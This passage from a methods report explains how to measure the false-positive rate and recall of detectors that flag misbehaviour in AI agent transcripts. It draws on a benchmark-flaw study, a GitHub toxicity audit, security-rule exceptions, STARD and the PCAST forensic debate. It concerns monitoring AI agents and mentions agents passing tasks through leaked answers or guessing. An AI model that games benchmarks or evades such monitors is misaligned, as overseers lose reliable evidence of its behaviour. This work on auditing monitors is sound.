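*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* follows much of this procedure. Its researchers built detectors for four kinds of benchmark flaw: leaked answers, failures of the agent's tools, unclear answer formats, and tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. They tuned the detectors on one set of transcripts, froze them, and ran them on transcripts from held-out tasks. For each benchmark, they aimed to label 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, and they weighted the results. For leaked answers, they labelled 333 of 1,081 transcripts.

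| Detector for leaked answers | False-positive rate, unweighted | Weighted | Recall, unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30% (81 of 271) | 16% | 84% (52 of 62) | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% (20 of 271) | 5% | 52% (32 of 62) | 42% |

Across the four flaws and two models, the weighted false-positive rates range from 3% to 16%, and recall ranges from 17% to 93%. As in the worked example, the intervals are narrower for the false-positive rate than for recall. GPT-5.4's detector for tool failures has a false-positive rate of 11% (10% to 12%), but its recall of 74% has an interval of 42% to 100% because reviewers confirmed only ten tool failures.

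GPT-5.4's false-positive rate for leaked answers was 7% on the development transcripts and 16% on the held-out ones, partly because the held-out set included a customer-service benchmark unlike anything in the development set. The detector mistook ordinary remarks in a conversation, such as which order contained a tablet, for leaked answers. The same model's false-positive rate for tool failures fell from 26% to 11%. The two sets came from different mixes of benchmarks, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of either change was due to tuning.

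The main weakness is that graders could see the detectors' output when they labelled the held-out transcripts, so the reported false-positive rates may be too low. They had labelled 770 development transcripts without seeing that output, but the researchers used those transcripts for tuning.

The researchers wanted about 100 confirmed flaws per detector to estimate recall, but found at most 62. They calculate that if 10% of transcripts have a flaw, finding 100 by random sampling requires labelling about 1,000 transcripts. At the 0.5% prevalence in the worked example, it would require about 20,000.

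### Reviewers who can see the model's label

Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) checked a much larger sample in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*. They had a small language model label 124,757 GitHub discussions as toxic or not. A second program, trained on an older dataset, then picked out 1,874 discussions where the model was most likely to be wrong. People reviewed all of these and changed 169 labels, mostly from non-toxic to toxic.

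To estimate how many errors remained, the researchers sampled 5,000 of the other 122,883 discussions, which the second program had judged not to need human review. They found 4 errors among 4,800 discussions that the language model had labelled non-toxic and 7 among 200 that it had labelled toxic. These results measure the errors left in the finished dataset. They understate the language model's own error rate, because its most doubtful labels had already gone to human reviewers.

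Rahman and colleagues call the 7 in 200 a "false-positive rate" of 3.5%, but it is a false-discovery share, like the rates in the Moltbook study. The model had labelled 805 discussions toxic, so at most about 28 wrong toxic labels remain among some 124,000 non-toxic discussions. The false-positive rate is therefore about 0.02%, with an upper limit of about 0.05%. By the same scaling, the finished dataset contains about 90% of the truly toxic discussions (roughly 78% to 97%).

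The F1 score of 0.972 that the paper reports for the automated part of the pipeline is also unweighted. The 5,000 discussions include about a quarter of the model's unreviewed toxic labels but only 4% of its non-toxic ones, so missed cases count for too little. Weighting would lower the score to about 0.92.

The reviewers could see the model's label because their task was to decide whether it was correct. On 500 discussions that two people reviewed separately, they agreed at a kappa of 0.978, which is very high for a subjective judgement. Many of these discussions were probably easy to judge, but two reviewers will also agree if both lean towards the label they are shown. Adding a second reviewer protects against individual mistakes, but preventing this shared influence requires hiding the label.

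### Small samples of large groups

Companies monitor the security of their computer systems with rules that raise an alert when they match suspicious activity. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exception. For *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) wrote a program to find these exceptions in the revision history of a public collection of rules. It flagged 1,642 of 8,234 revisions.

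One researcher reviewed 120 revisions, 60 of them flagged and 15 from each of four unflagged groups. The researchers excluded 27 (22.5%) that the reviewer could not decide on. Of the 58 flagged revisions with a decision, 48 had been flagged correctly, a precision of 83% (71% to 90%). That implies a false-positive rate of about 4% (roughly 2% to 7%).

The recall estimate of 91% is much less secure. Only 15 labelled items represent one unflagged group of 5,861 revisions. The rater reached a decision on 13 of these items and found no missed exceptions. That result is consistent with a true share as high as 21%, which would mean about 1,200 missed exceptions and a recall of about 50%. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran acknowledge the problem by calling the 91% a point estimate and giving it no overall interval.

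They also corrected the program after labelling the sample, then recalculated its accuracy on the same 120 revisions. They argue that the human labels remain valid when the program changes. That is true, but the sample is no longer independent of the program, and the paper illustrates one of the corrections with a revision from the validation sample. The corrections also moved six revisions from unflagged to flagged. Those six had been sampled as unflagged revisions, with different probabilities from the revisions originally flagged, so they should not count equally with the others when calculating precision.

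The paper discloses these weaknesses. It says that the rater discussed 15 of the items with an AI assistant during labelling, and that a second rater would be the most valuable addition to the work.

### What medical journals ask for

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is a standard checklist of 30 items that every report on a medical test's accuracy should contain. Several of them apply to misbehaviour detectors almost unchanged.

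| STARD asks researchers to report | Equivalent for a detector |
|---|---|
| Where and when they found participants, and whether these form a consecutive, random or convenience series | Which logs and dates the records came from, and how the evaluator chose them |
| Whether they set cut-offs in advance | Whether the evaluator fixed the threshold before seeing the labels |
| Whether the people who judged the true condition knew the test result | Whether reviewers saw the detector's verdict |
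| How they handled indeterminate results | What happened to undecided transcripts |
| The intended sample size and the reason for it | How many flagged and unflagged records the evaluator planned to label, and why |
| The other diagnoses among people without the condition | The kinds of benign run in the sample |
| The full table of test results against true conditions, with intervals for the accuracy estimates | The two-by-two table, with intervals for each rate |

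Bossuyt and colleagues also stress that a test's error rates vary with the setting, as in the Lyme disease studies, and with the tests that patients have already had.

Following STARD does not guarantee a good study, because the checklist covers only reporting. A study whose reviewers saw every test result can comply by disclosing this, and readers can then judge how far to trust the result. The checklist has had a modest influence. After the original 2003 version appeared, reports improved by an average of only 1.4 items. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of bedside ultrasound included an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, and only five reported following STARD.

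Medical AI has had its own version, STARD-AI, since 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it places more emphasis on where the data came from, how people annotated it, and whether researchers tested the system on outside data. Reporting these details would reveal much of the reuse that makes a gold set unreliable. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* warns that the checklist's length may discourage researchers from using it, and that AI may develop faster than the guideline.

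### The dispute over forensic evidence

Forensic science has had a fiercer argument about the same question. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), by PCAST, a council of scientists that advised President Obama, examined methods in which an examiner decides whether two samples, such as fingerprints or marks on bullets, match. In a later addendum, PCAST argued that the only way to establish the reliability of a method that depends on human judgement is to test how often examiners get the right answer. It calls this a black-box test because the test measures only the examiners' answers, not how they reached them.

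PCAST wanted several such studies, by independent groups and on varied samples, and it wanted error rates reported with an upper bound. In the FBI's tests of fingerprint examiners, for example, the error rate was about 1 in 600, but it could be as high as 1 in 300 after allowing for sampling error. Slides on the Department of Justice website summarise the findings for seven methods. Two had clear evidence of reliability, three had no empirical tests, and one had a single properly designed test. The range of cases in which the seventh is reliable was still an open question.

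The FBI (2016), which runs its own forensic laboratory, objected that the PCAST report invented its criteria, applied them inconsistently and never said how many studies would be enough. The prosecutors' association NDAA (2016) complained that PCAST cited no authority for requiring black-box studies and wrongly treated forensic comparison as a branch of metrology, the science of measurement. The NDAA also argued that courts should decide what evidence to admit.

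How many studies are enough is a fair question, and it applies to detectors too. A confidence interval shows whether a sample is large enough for one population, but no formula gives the number of populations an evaluator must test before making a general claim. The other objections are mostly about who sets the rules for courtrooms, and they don't offer another way to find out how often an examiner is wrong.

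PCAST's argument applies well to language models. Nobody can yet verify a detector by inspecting how it reaches a verdict, and its written explanation can be fluent but wrong, as it was for the run with the slowed clock. So an evaluator has to count the detector's errors on cases where people have independently established the answer.

### When a full audit isn't possible

The most common obstacle is the time human review takes. The 1,874 human reviews in the GitHub study took about 16 hours, or some 30 seconds each, but half of the discussions had no more than 41 words. Agent transcripts can be thousands of lines long. If each one takes ten minutes to read, having two people each read all 1,200 runs in the worked example would take 400 hours in total.

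An evaluator who cares mainly about false alarms can save most of this time by labelling few unflagged runs. Labelling the 200 flags alone would take about 67 hours. Even if 5% of the unflagged runs were misbehaviour that the detector had missed, the false-positive rate would be 0.21% instead of 0.20%. A smaller sample of flags may also be enough, since 20 false alarms in 50 flags would give a range of about 0.13% to 0.28%.

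The evaluator still needs to mix in some unflagged runs to hide the detector's verdicts. Adding 200 would bring the total to about 133 hours. An audit like this supports a claim about the false-positive rate, but the evaluator should say that recall is unmeasured or give its very wide range.

Reviewers may be unable to read some records because users have not agreed to let people read their conversations. Companies also do not release their own rules to researchers, which is partly why Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used a public collection. If reviewers can read only some customers' records, the audit supports a false-positive rate for those customers only.

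The evaluator can also calculate how much the unreadable records could change the result. Suppose reviewers can't open 60 of the 200 sampled flags, and 56 of the other 140 are false alarms. The share of false alarms is then between 28% (if all 60 are correct) and 58% (if all 60 are false alarms), which puts the false-positive rate between 0.14% and 0.29% before allowing for sampling error. Dropping the 60 would give 0.20% and hide this uncertainty. Removing names and other personal details may let reviewers read more of the records, as long as it doesn't remove evidence of misbehaviour.

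The third difficulty is drift. An audit covers one version of a detector in one period, but detectors, agents and the agents' users all change, so a false-positive rate measured in September is only indirect evidence about the rate in December. In the collection of security rules, the median rule was 492 days old when maintainers added an exception, so developers may still be adjusting a detector long after its first audit.

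Repeating a small audit every month is usually more useful than doing one large audit and relying on it for a year. Between audits, the evaluator can watch the flag rate, which takes no extra work. A sudden change shows that the detector or the records have changed. But a steady flag rate doesn't prove that the false-positive rate is steady, because real misbehaviour could fall while false alarms rise.

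### Matching the claim to the evidence

The figures below are from the worked example where possible, and the others are invented.

| Evidence | Strongest accurate claim |
|---|---|
| A gold set that developers used to build or tune the detector | This version passes our gold set. |
| The number of flags, with no labels | If misbehaviour is rare, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate of 0.5%. |
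| Hand-picked benign items that developers held out, with blind labels | The detector wrongly flagged 3 of 200 held-out benign items of these kinds. |
| A random sample of flags, with labels from reviewers who saw the verdicts | Reviewers accepted 60% of the flags they checked. |
| A random sample of flags mixed with some unflagged runs, with blind labels | About 40% of flags were false. The false-positive rate was about 0.20% (0.17% to 0.24%), assuming that misbehaviour is rare. We have no useful estimate of recall. |
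| The same audit, but reviewers could read only some customers' records | The false-positive rate was about 0.20% among customers who allow human review. |
| Large random samples of flagged and unflagged runs, with blind labels | In these 100,000 runs from September, this version had a false-positive rate of 0.20% (0.17% to 0.24%) and recall of about 60% (30% to 93%). |
| The full audit, repeated every month on new samples | The estimated false-positive rate stayed between 0.15% and 0.30% in each of the last six months. |
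| Full audits by independent groups in several populations | The false-positive rate was below 0.4% in all five populations tested, including the upper ends of the intervals. |
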